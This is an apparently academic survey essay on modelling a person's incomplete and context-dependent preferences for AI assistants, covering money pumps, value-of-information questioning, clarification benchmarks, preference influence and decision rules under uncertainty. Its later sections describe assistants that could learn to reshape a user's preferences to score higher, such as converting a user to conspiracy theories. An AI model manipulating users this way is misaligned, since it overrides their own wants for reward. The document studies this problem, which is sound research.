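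The objection counts against anyone who claims to have found the customer's real preference. It counts less against Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which would leave cake and fruit unranked, or against Armstrong, who constructs a utility function without claiming that the person already had it. But if there is no rational agent inside Ana with consistent preferences, a designer needs some other reason to construct a consistent ranking for her. One possible reason is that inconsistent or incomplete preferences could lead her to lose something she values.

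### How an incomplete ranking could cost Ana money

Suppose Ana has accepted A+, the job abroad with the small raise. A recruiter offers to swap it for B, the job near her parents. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she might agree. The recruiter then offers to swap B for A, the job abroad without the raise. She doesn't prefer B to A either, so she might agree again. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with the job she started with, at lower pay. Ruth Chang suggested a money pump like this in 1997, and Gustafsson uses it to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

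AI researchers have often drawn a broader conclusion, that any sufficiently advanced system will act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise it would lose things it values. They commonly say that theorems prove this. Thornley (2023) examines the theorems they cite in *There are no coherence theorems* and finds that none proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness as an axiom and does not address exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that leave an agent worse off, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The case for completeness therefore depends on whether money pumps work.

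This one doesn't force Ana to trade, because she can refuse either swap without acting against her preferences. If she refuses the second, she has only exchanged one job for another that she likes no less. To be sure of avoiding the loss, she can follow Thornley's proposed rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she gives up A+, the rule stops her from taking A, so she keeps B even though she still has no ranking of A and B.

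The rule never makes her act against her preferences if they are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she gave up A+ and the rule later made her take the worse of two remaining jobs. The rule must have excluded the better job because it was worse than A+, so the other job was worse than A+ too. She would have foreseen that giving up A+ could lead only to something worse, and she would have kept it.

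Gustafsson objects that the rule gives weight to A+ when Ana can only choose between A and B. Regretting A+ at that point is like finishing a bad meal because you have paid for it. On this view, only the options still open should guide a choice, so taking A isn't irrational. Her mistake was to give up A+ when she might later end up with A. Gustafsson concludes that a rational person with incomplete preferences must avoid such risks when they can't lead to anything she would prefer.

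Being cautious in this way can also cost money. Gustafsson constructs a longer series of choices to show it, which works like this for Ana if she currently has the job abroad and knows all the steps in advance:

1. She can pay $1 to keep the job abroad and end the process, or go on.
2. She can pay $2 to keep the job abroad and end the process, or go on.
3. She can take the job near her parents for nothing, or go on.
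4. She can keep the job abroad for nothing, or pay $1 and take the job near her parents.

Suppose Ana reasons cautiously, starting from the end. At step 4 she might keep the job abroad for nothing or pay $1 for the job near her parents, because a $1 difference doesn't settle which job she prefers. Going on from step 3 therefore risks paying that $1, so she would take the job near her parents at step 3. At step 2 she might pay $2 to keep the job abroad or go on to the job near her parents, because she can't rank those outcomes either. Going on from step 1 therefore risks paying $2. To avoid that, she pays $1 at step 1 to keep the job abroad, even though she could have kept it for nothing by going on to step 4.

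Thornley's rule blocks this money pump too. If Ana declines to pay $1 for a job, she can't later pay $2 for it. If she turns down the free job near her parents at step 3, she can't pay for it at step 4. She ends up with one of the two jobs and all her money. Gustafsson's argument works only if options she has given up shouldn't affect what she does next. That principle is plausible for a bad meal but less so here, because she remembers A+ only to decide between two jobs when her preferences leave the choice open.

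### What the rule costs

Following Thornley's rule requires remembering which offers one has turned down. Two people with the same preferences and the same current offers may have to act differently because one of them once turned down a better offer. Ana might forget some of these past offers over the years, but her assistant could easily keep a list.

Taken literally, the rule can also do harm when something unexpected happens. Suppose Ana gives up A+ for B, the employer near her parents goes bankrupt, and the employer abroad will now take her back only without the raise, which is option A. The rule forbids A because it is worse than A+, so Ana would have to stay unemployed. Thornley's guarantee doesn't apply because she didn't foresee the bankruptcy.

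Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version that avoids this difficulty. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given what is available now, then considers past options only to choose among those plans. Under this rule, Ana takes A because she prefers it to having no job. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never picks a plan when a better one is available, even when outcomes are uncertain.

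Another possible drawback is that the rule might gradually complete Ana's preferences. After giving up A+, she will always choose B over A, which looks just like a preference for B. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why not subagents* (2023), argue that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in ways that fill the gaps. Thornley replies that they consider only a shortsighted rule, under which an agent refuses a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the new option below the current one. Such an agent, if it has A, will refuse B even when it could then swap B for A+. An agent that looks ahead can accept both trades without ranking A and B.

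Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have started towards the water. If the agent knows what choices lie ahead, the rule adds no preference that wasn't already in its choice of plan. If the agent doesn't know, and new options keep appearing, some gaps in its preferences may close. But Petersen proves that, in a class of such cases, the agent will always leave some options unranked, however many choices it faces.

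Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Small amendment arguments* about the small-improvement test that reveals gaps like Ana's. They treat the test as one of three related arguments and work out when each reveals incomplete preferences. They find that these arguments need not show any problem for rational choice, and suggest that the arguments do so only if the person's ranking is in fact complete.

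The threat of a money pump is therefore a weak reason to merge Ana's preferences, since an assistant that remembers what she has turned down can easily protect her. Even a working money pump would show only that she needs some ranking of the jobs, not which one. If the assistant picked a ranking to protect her from an unusually persistent recruiter, she could lose much more than a small raise.

### Several acceptable descriptions of one person

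Steiner's later essay series "Reducing Goodhart" makes a broader case against looking for a single correct function. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less accurate when people optimise it. For instance, a school judged on a 100-question test may teach its pupils only those 100 answers. Researchers often describe value learning in the same way, with a system that learns an approximation of a person's true values, optimises it too hard and produces an outcome the person would hate.

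In the final essay, *Goodhart*, Steiner rejects the assumption that a person has true values that the system could get wrong. A person is a physical system, and working out what they want requires choices about how to describe them. Several descriptions can fit every fact about Ana, including the exact state of her brain, and still differ on what she wants. Steiner holds that all of them can be acceptable. Goodhart's law then becomes the claim that too much optimisation drives one reasonable description of a person's values away from the others.

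How an assistant should treat disagreement between its models of Ana depends on whether exactly one model is true or all of them are ways of describing her. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them give an unusual meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000. The average is 101.8, far above that of a familiar meal that all ten models rate at 8. If exactly one model were true and each were equally likely, averaging would make sense and the unusual meal would be a good bet. But if the models are ten ways of describing the same person, the high score is a sign that one description has stopped making sense, not a one-in-ten chance that the person would love the meal.

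Steiner argues that an assistant should decide which descriptions to use by learning how people want to be modelled. Ana would reject a model in which she wanted everything she did, however well it fits her behaviour. She might accept one that treats her weekday and weekend choices as equally her own. Under this approach, her opinion of a model counts as evidence, along with how well the model predicts her behaviour.

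Steiner and Armstrong both think that people's preferences are underdefined, and that designers should stop searching for hidden true values and can instead build something the person would find reasonable. In the discussion below the essay, Steiner credits these ideas more to Armstrong. The two differ over what to build. Armstrong wants the process to end in a utility function because utility functions are stable. Steiner has little interest in building imperfect functions with current tools and would rather look for methods that can learn the whole structure of how people understand themselves.

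A designer could therefore accept nearly everything Steiner says about true values and still build Armstrong's function for practical reasons, but could no longer defend it by saying that it describes what Ana really wants.

### Preferences that come from several values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to merging for a different reason. They argue that a utility function discards the values behind a person's preferences, such as health, honesty and beauty. It might record that Ana prefers one film to another, but not that she found the first funny and the second cruel. An assistant that doesn't know her reasons will have trouble predicting what she would think of a film unlike either.

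They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. First, the person evaluates the options on each relevant value separately. Next, they weigh those evaluations against each other as far as they can in that situation, which may leave some options unranked. Then they act on whatever ranking they have. When Ana chooses a train ticket, she weighs price against comfort and ranks every option. For the job offers, the second stage leaves a gap in the ranking, and a model with all three stages can show where that gap came from.

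Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single utility function can work well for a narrow task, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are usually willing to trade off their values within it. They see problems when a system applies the same function across a person's whole life.

Their argument applies even to a function that accounts for context. In an earlier example, the best café was worth 10 to Ana on a workday and 8 at a weekend. An assistant that used this function to choose a café would do no harm. But an assistant that tried to maximise the total over the year could raise it by turning weekends into workdays, perhaps by encouraging Ana to take extra shifts. The numbers were meant to compare cafés on a given day, but adding them up also compares the days.

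Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should rank courses of action only when they involve the same contexts at the same times. The assistant could compare two cafés for Saturday, but it would not rank a year with more weekends against a year with fewer, so it would have no consistent reason to push Ana towards either year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems. They accept that other researchers' suggestions, to balance the scores between contexts or to keep the system uncertain about the right function, might also work.

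They also warn that a system with a complete ranking might steer people towards a particular career before they have formed a preference. If the merged function ranked the job abroad slightly higher, the assistant might mention its advantages more often, and Ana might come to want it. Her choice would then seem to confirm the ranking, even though the ranking had helped to produce it. An assistant that left the jobs unranked would have no such reason to favour one.

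Conflicting preferences can also be merged before anyone decides to merge them, because developers mostly align AI systems with data from forced choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* calls this procedure "flawed from the start". The paper proposes changing the assistance game so that the payoff is a list of numbers, one for each competing utility, instead of a single total.

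Someone who favours merging can rightly reply that an assistant has to act and that any action amounts to ranking the options, but that ranking isn't necessarily Ana's. If she has to answer both employers by Friday and can't be reached, the assistant might accept one job to stop both offers from lapsing. It would have no reason to record that she prefers that job, or to use the choice to guide later ones.

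For most of Ana's daily requests, then, the assistant can safely use a separate function for each kind of task, with weights that she would recognise as her own. The case for a single function covering everything is much weaker, because its practical benefits depend mainly on the stability of very powerful systems and it would require exchange rates between her values that Ana may not have.

### The circle of meta-preferences

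Steiner's proposal seems circular. To learn how Ana wants to be modelled, the assistant has to interpret what she says and does, but it already needs a model of her to do that. Steiner accepts that the approach is self-referential and doesn't regard this as a fault.

Using a person's preferences to decide how to model her preferences is circular. This does no harm if different starting assumptions lead to the same conclusion, but they may not. Suppose Ana says that her stated plans should count for more than her impulses, but she switches off every reminder based on those plans. An assistant that starts by giving more weight to what she says will conclude that her words should count for more. One that starts by giving more weight to what she does will conclude that her actions should, so both assistants end up confirming the approach they started with.

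Armstrong tries to avoid the circle by arranging meta-preferences in levels, so that each one can affect only those below it. The system combines the highest level first, by a standard method that the designers supply, and uses the result to adjust the next level down. This keeps a preference from strengthening itself. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so without the levels it could keep increasing its own weight by giving simple preferences extra weight. But the designers choose the order of the levels and the standard method, so Armstrong's approach, like Steiner's, has a starting point that Ana didn't choose.

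The levels also leave some preferences out. Most people dislike having values imposed on them, and if a machine told Ana "this is what you really prefer", she would probably disagree, whatever preference it named. Armstrong counts this reaction as a real preference and has no complete way to handle it. One suggestion is to involve the person in building the function, which would make them more likely to accept it. Another is that a system confident in the function's safety might subtly shift the person's preferences towards it. Shifting Ana's preferences would remove her objection without answering it, and her later agreement would not be evidence that the function suits her.

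### Situations nobody has met before

Descriptions of a person that agree about ordinary life can disagree about new situations. Steiner, commenting on Armstrong, gives the example of someone who wants to stay healthy. Today it makes no difference whether this means being well in general or keeping their present organs in good condition. If artificial organs became better than natural ones, the first meaning would favour replacing them and the second would not. The person's past choices fit both meanings, because the question never came up.

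A single utility function has the advantage of always giving an answer, but that answer may depend on how the system happened to extend the person's preferences to new situations. Armstrong accepts that standard machine learning can't yet extend all preferences reliably. For instance, someone may value happy experiences without knowing how to tell whether an unfamiliar kind of machine has them.

A commenter on Steiner's critique argues that this is the ordinary problem of generalising from examples, which AI researchers have to solve anyway. Steiner replies that "generalising" can mean several things. A system that learns to convert the handwritten numbers 0 to 20 into binary may do well on new examples of those numbers and still fail on 33. There is a correct answer for 33, but Ana's values may not yet determine one for artificial organs.

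Steiner would rather keep the world away from situations in which reasonable models of people conflict badly. On this view, the idea of a human preference stops making sense in those situations, so avoiding them would not mean missing a wonderful future. Another commenter objects that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. On a smaller scale, if Ana becomes ill, her assistant could keep answering her friends in her style or stop answering them, and she has never considered either option.

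## Asking the person, and how asking can change the answer

Ana's assistant could ask her now what it should do about her friends' messages if she became ill. Asking is often the easiest way to find out what someone wants. But every question takes time, and on some matters she would form an answer only when asked.

### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists judge a question by how much the answer would improve the next decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants. The assistant first works out the value of the best action it could take now. Then, for each possible answer, it revises its probabilities as if it had heard that answer and finds the best action.

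value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − value of the best action now

The assistant asks only if this value is greater than the cost of asking.

On the Wednesday holiday, the assistant thought there was a 40% chance that Ana would be working. Without asking, it would book the lively café, which has an expected value of 6.4 points. If it asks, it can book the quiet café for 10 points when she is working and the lively one for 8 when she isn't. The expected value is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8, so asking adds 2.4 points. If interrupting her subtracts 0.5 points, the assistant should ask. On an ordinary Wednesday, when she is 95% likely to be working, asking would add only 0.25 points, raising the expected value from 9.65 to 9.9, so the assistant should book the quiet café without asking.

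An answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do. If both cafés serve tea and coffee, asking Ana which drink she wants won't affect the booking, even if the assistant has no idea what she will say. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this objection to methods that choose questions by how much information they yield. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes one such method for getting to know a new user.

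The best choice also depends on whether Ana can correct a mistake. Suppose she would notice a wrong booking and change it, which would take 1 point off the value to her. If the assistant books the lively café straight away, there is a 40% chance she will have to correct it, so the expected value is 8.8 − 0.4 = 8.4. Asking first gives 8.8 − 0.5 = 8.3, so booking straight away is slightly better.

The same formula goes wrong with the job offers if the assistant assumes that Ana must have a ranking. Suppose it gives equal probability to two utility functions. One gives the job abroad 10 points and the job near her parents 5, and the other reverses these numbers. Each job then has an expected value of 7.5 points. If the assistant expects a truthful answer to "Which do you prefer?", it calculates that asking will raise this to 10. After subtracting the 0.5-point penalty for asking, the question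 seems to be worth 2 points.

But Ana has no ranking. If she has to name a job, she may say "abroad" at noon and "near my parents" at one o'clock. The assistant becomes certain of whichever answer it gets, and the question wastes her time. The assistant's model of how she answers leaves out the possibility that she has no ranking and would answer at random, in which case her answer can't lead to a better choice. If the model gave that possibility a probability of 90%, the question would be worth only 0.25 points and the assistant wouldn't ask it.

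### Learning from decisions made under uncertainty

An assistant can sometimes learn about a trade-off by watching instead of asking. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that decisions are most informative when the person doesn't know what will happen. Its first example is whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, whatever they think about public health and personal freedom. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who weigh the two differently will make different decisions.

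Ana's umbrella works the same way. Suppose *c* measures how bad it is for her to carry it on a dry day, and 1 − *c* measures how bad it is to get wet. She should then take it whenever the chance of rain is at least *c*. If she takes it at 30% and leaves it at home at 20%, *c* lies between 0.2 and 0.3, so getting wet is roughly two to four times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella on a dry day. We could not learn this from forecasts of 0% and 100%, because she would make the same choices with any value of *c*.

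Laidlaw and Russell also prove how many decisions are enough. To estimate *c* to within ε, with a probability of error no greater than δ, a learner needs at most

ln(2/δ) / (*p* × ε)

decisions, where *p* measures how often the person faces probabilities close to *c*. If all forecasts are equally common, *p* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find Ana's threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If forecasts near her threshold were ten times rarer, the number would be 738.

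The method tolerates some irrationality. If Ana ignores part of the forecast, the learner can still recover *c* if it knows which part. Under further conditions it can do so without knowing, though it needs more decisions. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proofs make strong assumptions. They assume that the learner knows the probabilities, knows that an umbrella is the right choice in rain, and takes Ana to be minimising her expected cost with whatever information she uses. They also assume that she has one fixed *c*. If she minds getting wet more on workdays, no single threshold will fit her choices, and the learner must again look for a hidden context.

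An assistant could ask Ana about choices with uncertain outcomes, such as whether she would still want a café with a 30% chance of being noisy. Laidlaw and Russell prefer observation where possible, because people may find such comparisons hard to judge in the abstract.

### Whether language models ask

Language models often treat an unclear request as if it were clear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the answer depends on the film. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled more than half of the ambiguous ones, and often 60% to 80%. This overstates their ability to spot ambiguity, since many also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. When asked only to answer the questions, no model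 requested clarification more than about 5% of the time. Adding relevant passages from Wikipedia made the models even less likely to ask.

More reasoning doesn't seem to make a model ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and found that it asked very few questions at any level above "low". They suggest that the model spends the extra effort on writing a better answer rather than on checking whether it has understood the request.

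In longer tasks, a model may discover that a detail is missing or unclear only after it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details hidden or made unclear. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The model had three attempts at each task and could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about these details.

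| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, model must ask | Programming tasks, all details given | Programming tasks, model must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop is partly a result of the design, because a model had to uncover every hidden detail to pass. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of them and still failed most tasks. But the models also asked many irrelevant questions. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 44% and 74% of their questions had nothing to do with a hidden detail. Training a smaller model to ask relevant questions improved both its questions and its success rate, including on the type of task it hadn't trained on. Ji, Zhang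 and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that incomplete instructions mainly led coding agents to guess.

A personal assistant also needs to ask about things that will matter later. In Wu, Zou and colleagues' *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), each of 20 simulated users has standing rules that they never volunteer. One user, for example, avoids crowded or loud events. The model first helps the user with everyday tasks and can ask questions as it does so. Later, it has to act while the user is offline. Without the relevant rule, the eight models tested acted correctly in 15% to 24% of later tasks. When the researchers supplied the rule, the models acted correctly in 83% to 97%. The first range is low because the researchers kept only tasks in which a sensible guess would break the rule.

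Wu and colleagues then separated three possible failures:

- **Not asking.** Even after the researchers explained that such questions could be useful, six of the eight models asked at most one in every seven sessions.
- **Asking about the wrong thing.** When the researchers told the models to ask one question per session, seven did so, but only 6% to 10% of their questions uncovered a rule.
- **Not using the reply.** Those seven models correctly applied 70% to 87% of the rules they had uncovered.

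The main difficulty was therefore knowing what to ask. In Li, Bose and colleagues' *PrefDisco* (2025), poor questioning sometimes made answers worse. The simulated users wanted different kinds of explanation for different problems, as a person might want technical terms when studying medicine but plain language in an emergency. The 21 models tested, now old, could take up to five turns but asked only about 1.5 questions on average. In 29% of model-task combinations, their answers suited the user less well than answers written without any attempt to personalise.

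Nguyen-Hien and colleagues got better results by calculating the value of each question. In simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk, their method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to draw on. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, their method satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as a model that always asked, but with one eleventh of the questions.

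All of these users were simulated, and nearly all had a definite answer that the right question would reveal. Trinh and colleagues kept only hidden details with exactly one correct resolution. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may conflict or depend on context, so there may be no single correct answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) does include users who contradict themselves or refuse to answer, and it finds that most models ask too little as a conversation goes on. These tests show that models miss answers they could have had, but not whether a model would notice that Ana has no answer about the jobs. A model trained to do well on them might keep asking her until she gave one.

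### What different kinds of answer can show

An assistant that restricts how users can reply also limits what it can learn from them. Dong and colleagues allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers, which makes the value of a question easier to calculate. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users reply in their own words, and use a language model to simulate likely replies.

| Answer format | What it helps the assistant distinguish | What it leaves unclear |
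|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A steady preference from a wavering one, if the assistant repeats the question | Whether wavering comes from a tie, a hidden context or the lack of a ranking |
| "No preference" | A preference from the lack of one | Whether the options are equally good or incomparable, or Ana just doesn't want to answer |
| "I can't compare them" | Incomparable options from equally good ones, if Ana uses the words that way | Whether more information would help her |
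| "It depends on…" | A preference that varies with context from one that doesn't | How much the context matters, and any influence that Ana hasn't noticed |
| Free text | Reasons, conditions and objections to the question itself | How to interpret what she wrote |

For the cafés, "it depends on whether I'm working" is by far the most useful reply. If the assistant asks on a Monday whether Ana likes quiet or lively places and accepts only one of the two, she will probably say "quiet". If the assistant applied that answer to the whole week, she would lose 5 points on each day of the weekend. From the longer reply, the assistant also learns to ask on a public holiday whether she is working. However, Ana can only name influences she is aware of, so she is unlikely to say that her choice depends on which café comes first in the list.

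The assistant should advise Ana differently if she has "no preference" between the jobs than if she "can't compare them", but people may not use the two phrases consistently. Wang doubted that people could label such cases reliably, and in the kidney experiments people seemed to choose a coin flip for several reasons. The small-improvement test can help the assistant rule out a tie, but it can't show whether Ana is unable to compare the jobs or only needs to know more about them.

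A free-text answer can separate these last two cases. "I'd need to see the office first" points to missing information, and "I know what both would be like, and I still can't say" points to incomparable options. The assistant still has to decide whether to take her words literally, and whether a longer reply is worth her time, since ticking a box is quicker than explaining.

### When the question changes the preference

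So far, we have valued questions by assuming that Ana's answer reports a preference she already had. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that a free question can't lower the expected value of acting, as long as the assistant chooses the best action after each answer. The proof assumes that the question changes only what the assistant knows, and not which actions are available or how much the person values each one. If people form some preferences when asked, the last assumption can fail.

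Suppose the assistant asks Ana, "Would you regret turning down the adventure?" She thinks about adventure, says yes and starts reading about flats abroad. If it had asked whether she would regret living far from her parents, she might have said yes and started looking at flats near them. Either way, the assistant records a preference that its question helped to create.

An assistant rewarded for satisfying a person's preferences can gain by asking questions that change them. Suppose Ana likes small restaurants that are hard to book. A table is worth 10 to her, but the assistant can get one only half the time, so its average score is 5. If a few questions taught her to like a chain that always has tables, worth 8 to her, its score would rise to 8. The assistant could learn in training to ask such questions because they lead to higher scores, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate her.

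Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In an ordinary model of decision-making, the same reward function applies at every step. In theirs, the reward function depends on the person's *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

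In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He objects to the first one, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. Over three steps, a system that maximises the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him, because doing so scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and showing him nothing scores 0. Bob's original preferences favour never showing him such material and his new ones favour always showing it, so no course of action is best by both.

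In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served this ambition would push him into a life he would then want to leave.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| What the system maximises | Main failure |
|---|---|
| The person's reactions at each moment | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
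| The final self's judgement of everything that happened | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays off even sooner |
| The initial self's judgement | It can lock in old preferences, or make the poet miserable |
| Judgement by the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still influence them |
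| Reactions at each moment, but only if preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The reaction to the next step alone | Some influence works at once, and the system can't plan ahead |
| Judgement by one reward function that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Improvements on doing nothing that every possible self would accept | There may be none |

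The sixth objective, under which the system plans only one step ahead, shows why shorter planning isn't a general solution. Converting Bob brings a benefit only after three steps, so this system would leave him alone. But clickbait gets a good reaction immediately and disappoints people later, and only a system that plans further ahead would take the disappointment into account.

The last objective is the safest of the eight because it requires that no possible self end up worse off, by its own standards, than if the system had done nothing. It is also the most likely to rule out useful help. A person who hates running until they take it up could have the same numbers as Bob, and many people would welcome encouragement to run. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

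The examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every possible reward function and how its actions affect the person. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict remains even with full information. In their model, people also have no direct way to express a preference about being influenced. For example, Bob can dislike conspiracy theories, but he can't separately object to a system that tries to change his mind.

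This model is also hard to apply to Ana's jobs, because it gives the person a reward function at every moment, and Ana has no ranking of the jobs before the assistant asks about them. Her initial preferences therefore can't show whether steering her abroad would be good. Her final preferences might favour whichever job the assistant had steered her towards. If one wording would make Ana adventurous and another would make her family-minded, the cautious last objective would rule out encouraging her either way.

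Later work mostly accepts this diagnosis and proposes a different aim. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences is the wrong test, since a system can pass it either by respecting people's choices or by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personalised assistants tend to treat the preferences they have already inferred as a fixed target. It cites a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran to redefine alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". Whoever does the regulating would still have to decide which influences to allow, as the designer does in Carroll and colleagues' work.

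Ana's assistant could take some precautions without settling that question. When it decides whether a question is worth asking, it could ignore any value that comes from changing her preferences, so that it never asks in order to make her easier to please. It could also mention both adventure and family when it asks about the jobs, or ask in two different ways on different days and leave the jobs unranked if her answers conflict. But even a balanced question would make her think about the choice, and she might form a preference she would not otherwise have had.

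## Acting while it remains unclear what the person wants

Ana is on a long flight and can't read messages. Her assistant has until this evening to book her summer holiday. Her past trips support two utility functions. The assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to the one in which she wants adventure and 0.4 to the one in which she wants rest. Staying at home scores 0 on both.

| Holiday | Adventure function (60%) | Rest function (40%) | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
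|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain trek | 10 | −3 | 4.8 | −3 | 6 |
| City break | 6 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Cottage | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An option's *regret* on a function is how far it scores below the best option on that function. The city break scores 4 below the best on the adventure function and 2 below on the rest function, so its largest regret is 4. An assistant that maximises the average score books the trek, one that maximises the lowest score books the cottage, and one that minimises the largest regret books the city break.

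### Where each rule goes wrong

An assistant that averages over what a person might want is less careful than it may seem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that a system that can't learn anything more about a reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain that the function was the average of the candidates. Ana's assistant would book the trek just as readily if it were certain that she valued it at 4.8.

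Averaging also requires a common scale, as in the café example. If the assistant doubled every score on the rest function, it would book the city break instead of the trek.

The other two rules need no probabilities, which helps if the 60% is only a guess, but they also compare scores from different functions. Multiplying every score on the rest function by five changes the option with the smallest regret from the city break to the cottage. The worst-case rule is even more fragile, because adding 10 to every score on the rest function makes the trek the safest choice, even though it changes nothing about what Ana would do.

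Caution can also waste value. The cottage has half the average value of the trek, and the worst-case rule would still choose it even if the chance that Ana wanted rest fell to 1%. The trek would then average 9.87 and the cottage 2.01. Caution doesn't always waste so much. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) compares the rules on random problems with three options and two scenarios, where each option's loss in each scenario is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The worst-case rule leads to an average loss of 0.343 and the regret rule to 0.329, while the lowest average any rule could reach is 0.325.

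*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains that minimising regret limits how bad a recommendation can be when the system knows only a set of possible utility functions. The city break, for example, is never more than 4 points worse than Ana's best option. But *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines regret relative to the menu, so the assistant's own choices can show a decoy effect, in which adding an option it wouldn't choose changes which of the others it picks. Suppose a silent retreat becomes available, worth −5 on the adventure function and 10 on the rest function. The assistant wouldn't book it, because its largest regret is 15. But adding it raises the city break's largest regret from 4 to 9, so the assistant switches to the cottage, whose largest regret is still 8.

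Another rule is to act only if every candidate function ranks the action above doing nothing. This *unanimity* rule needs neither probabilities nor a common scale. It excludes the trek, which scores below staying at home on the rest function, but it doesn't rank the cottage against the city break. It can also rule out every action. Suppose the assistant adds a third candidate, with a probability of 1%, on which Ana is exhausted and would rather stay at home. No holiday now has unanimous support, so the assistant gives up all the places. A learner with many candidates will usually have at least one that ranks a given action below doing nothing. The designer could ignore very unlikely candidates, but would then have to choose a probability threshold.

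Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, discusses similar rules for public policy and finds that the hard part is choosing among the options that no other option beats. Manski also rejects acting on the simplest theory that fits the data, because nobody has shown that this leads to good decisions. The same objection applies to an assistant that picks one plausible utility function for Ana and ignores the others.

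The assistant could instead keep options open by paying to hold both the trek and the cottage until Ana lands. If she then picks the one that suits her better, she gets 10 or 3, which averages 7.2 before the fee. An assistant that maximises the average would pay up to 2.4 points for the hold, and one that minimises regret would pay up to 4. One that follows the worst-case rule would pay only 1, so the most cautious of the three rules gives the assistant the least reason to find out what Ana wants. Under that rule, the assistant books the cottage if it can't hold both, and her worst result is 2, if she wants adventure. With the hold, her worst result before the fee is 3, if she wants rest.

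Many options can't be held, so an assistant that always waits will miss good ones. Waiting also may not help Ana decide. If she wants both adventure and rest and can't weigh one against the other, she may find the holidays just as hard to rank when she lands, though holding them would still leave the choice with her.

### When to leave the decision to the person

Now suppose the assistant can reach Ana and is considering buying her a non-refundable festival ticket. It estimates that the ticket is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0.

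- If the assistant buys the ticket, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it lets Ana decide and she judges correctly, she accepts only when the ticket is good for her, so the average value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.
- If she errs at rate *e*, she misses some good tickets and accepts some bad ones. The average value is 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

Leaving the decision to Ana, or *deferral*, is therefore better than buying the ticket as long as *e* is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the assistant should defer if Ana is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. If it were 95% sure that she would like the festival, deferring would be better only if she erred less than 5% of the time. If it were certain, deferring would gain nothing and would be worse on average if she ever made mistakes.

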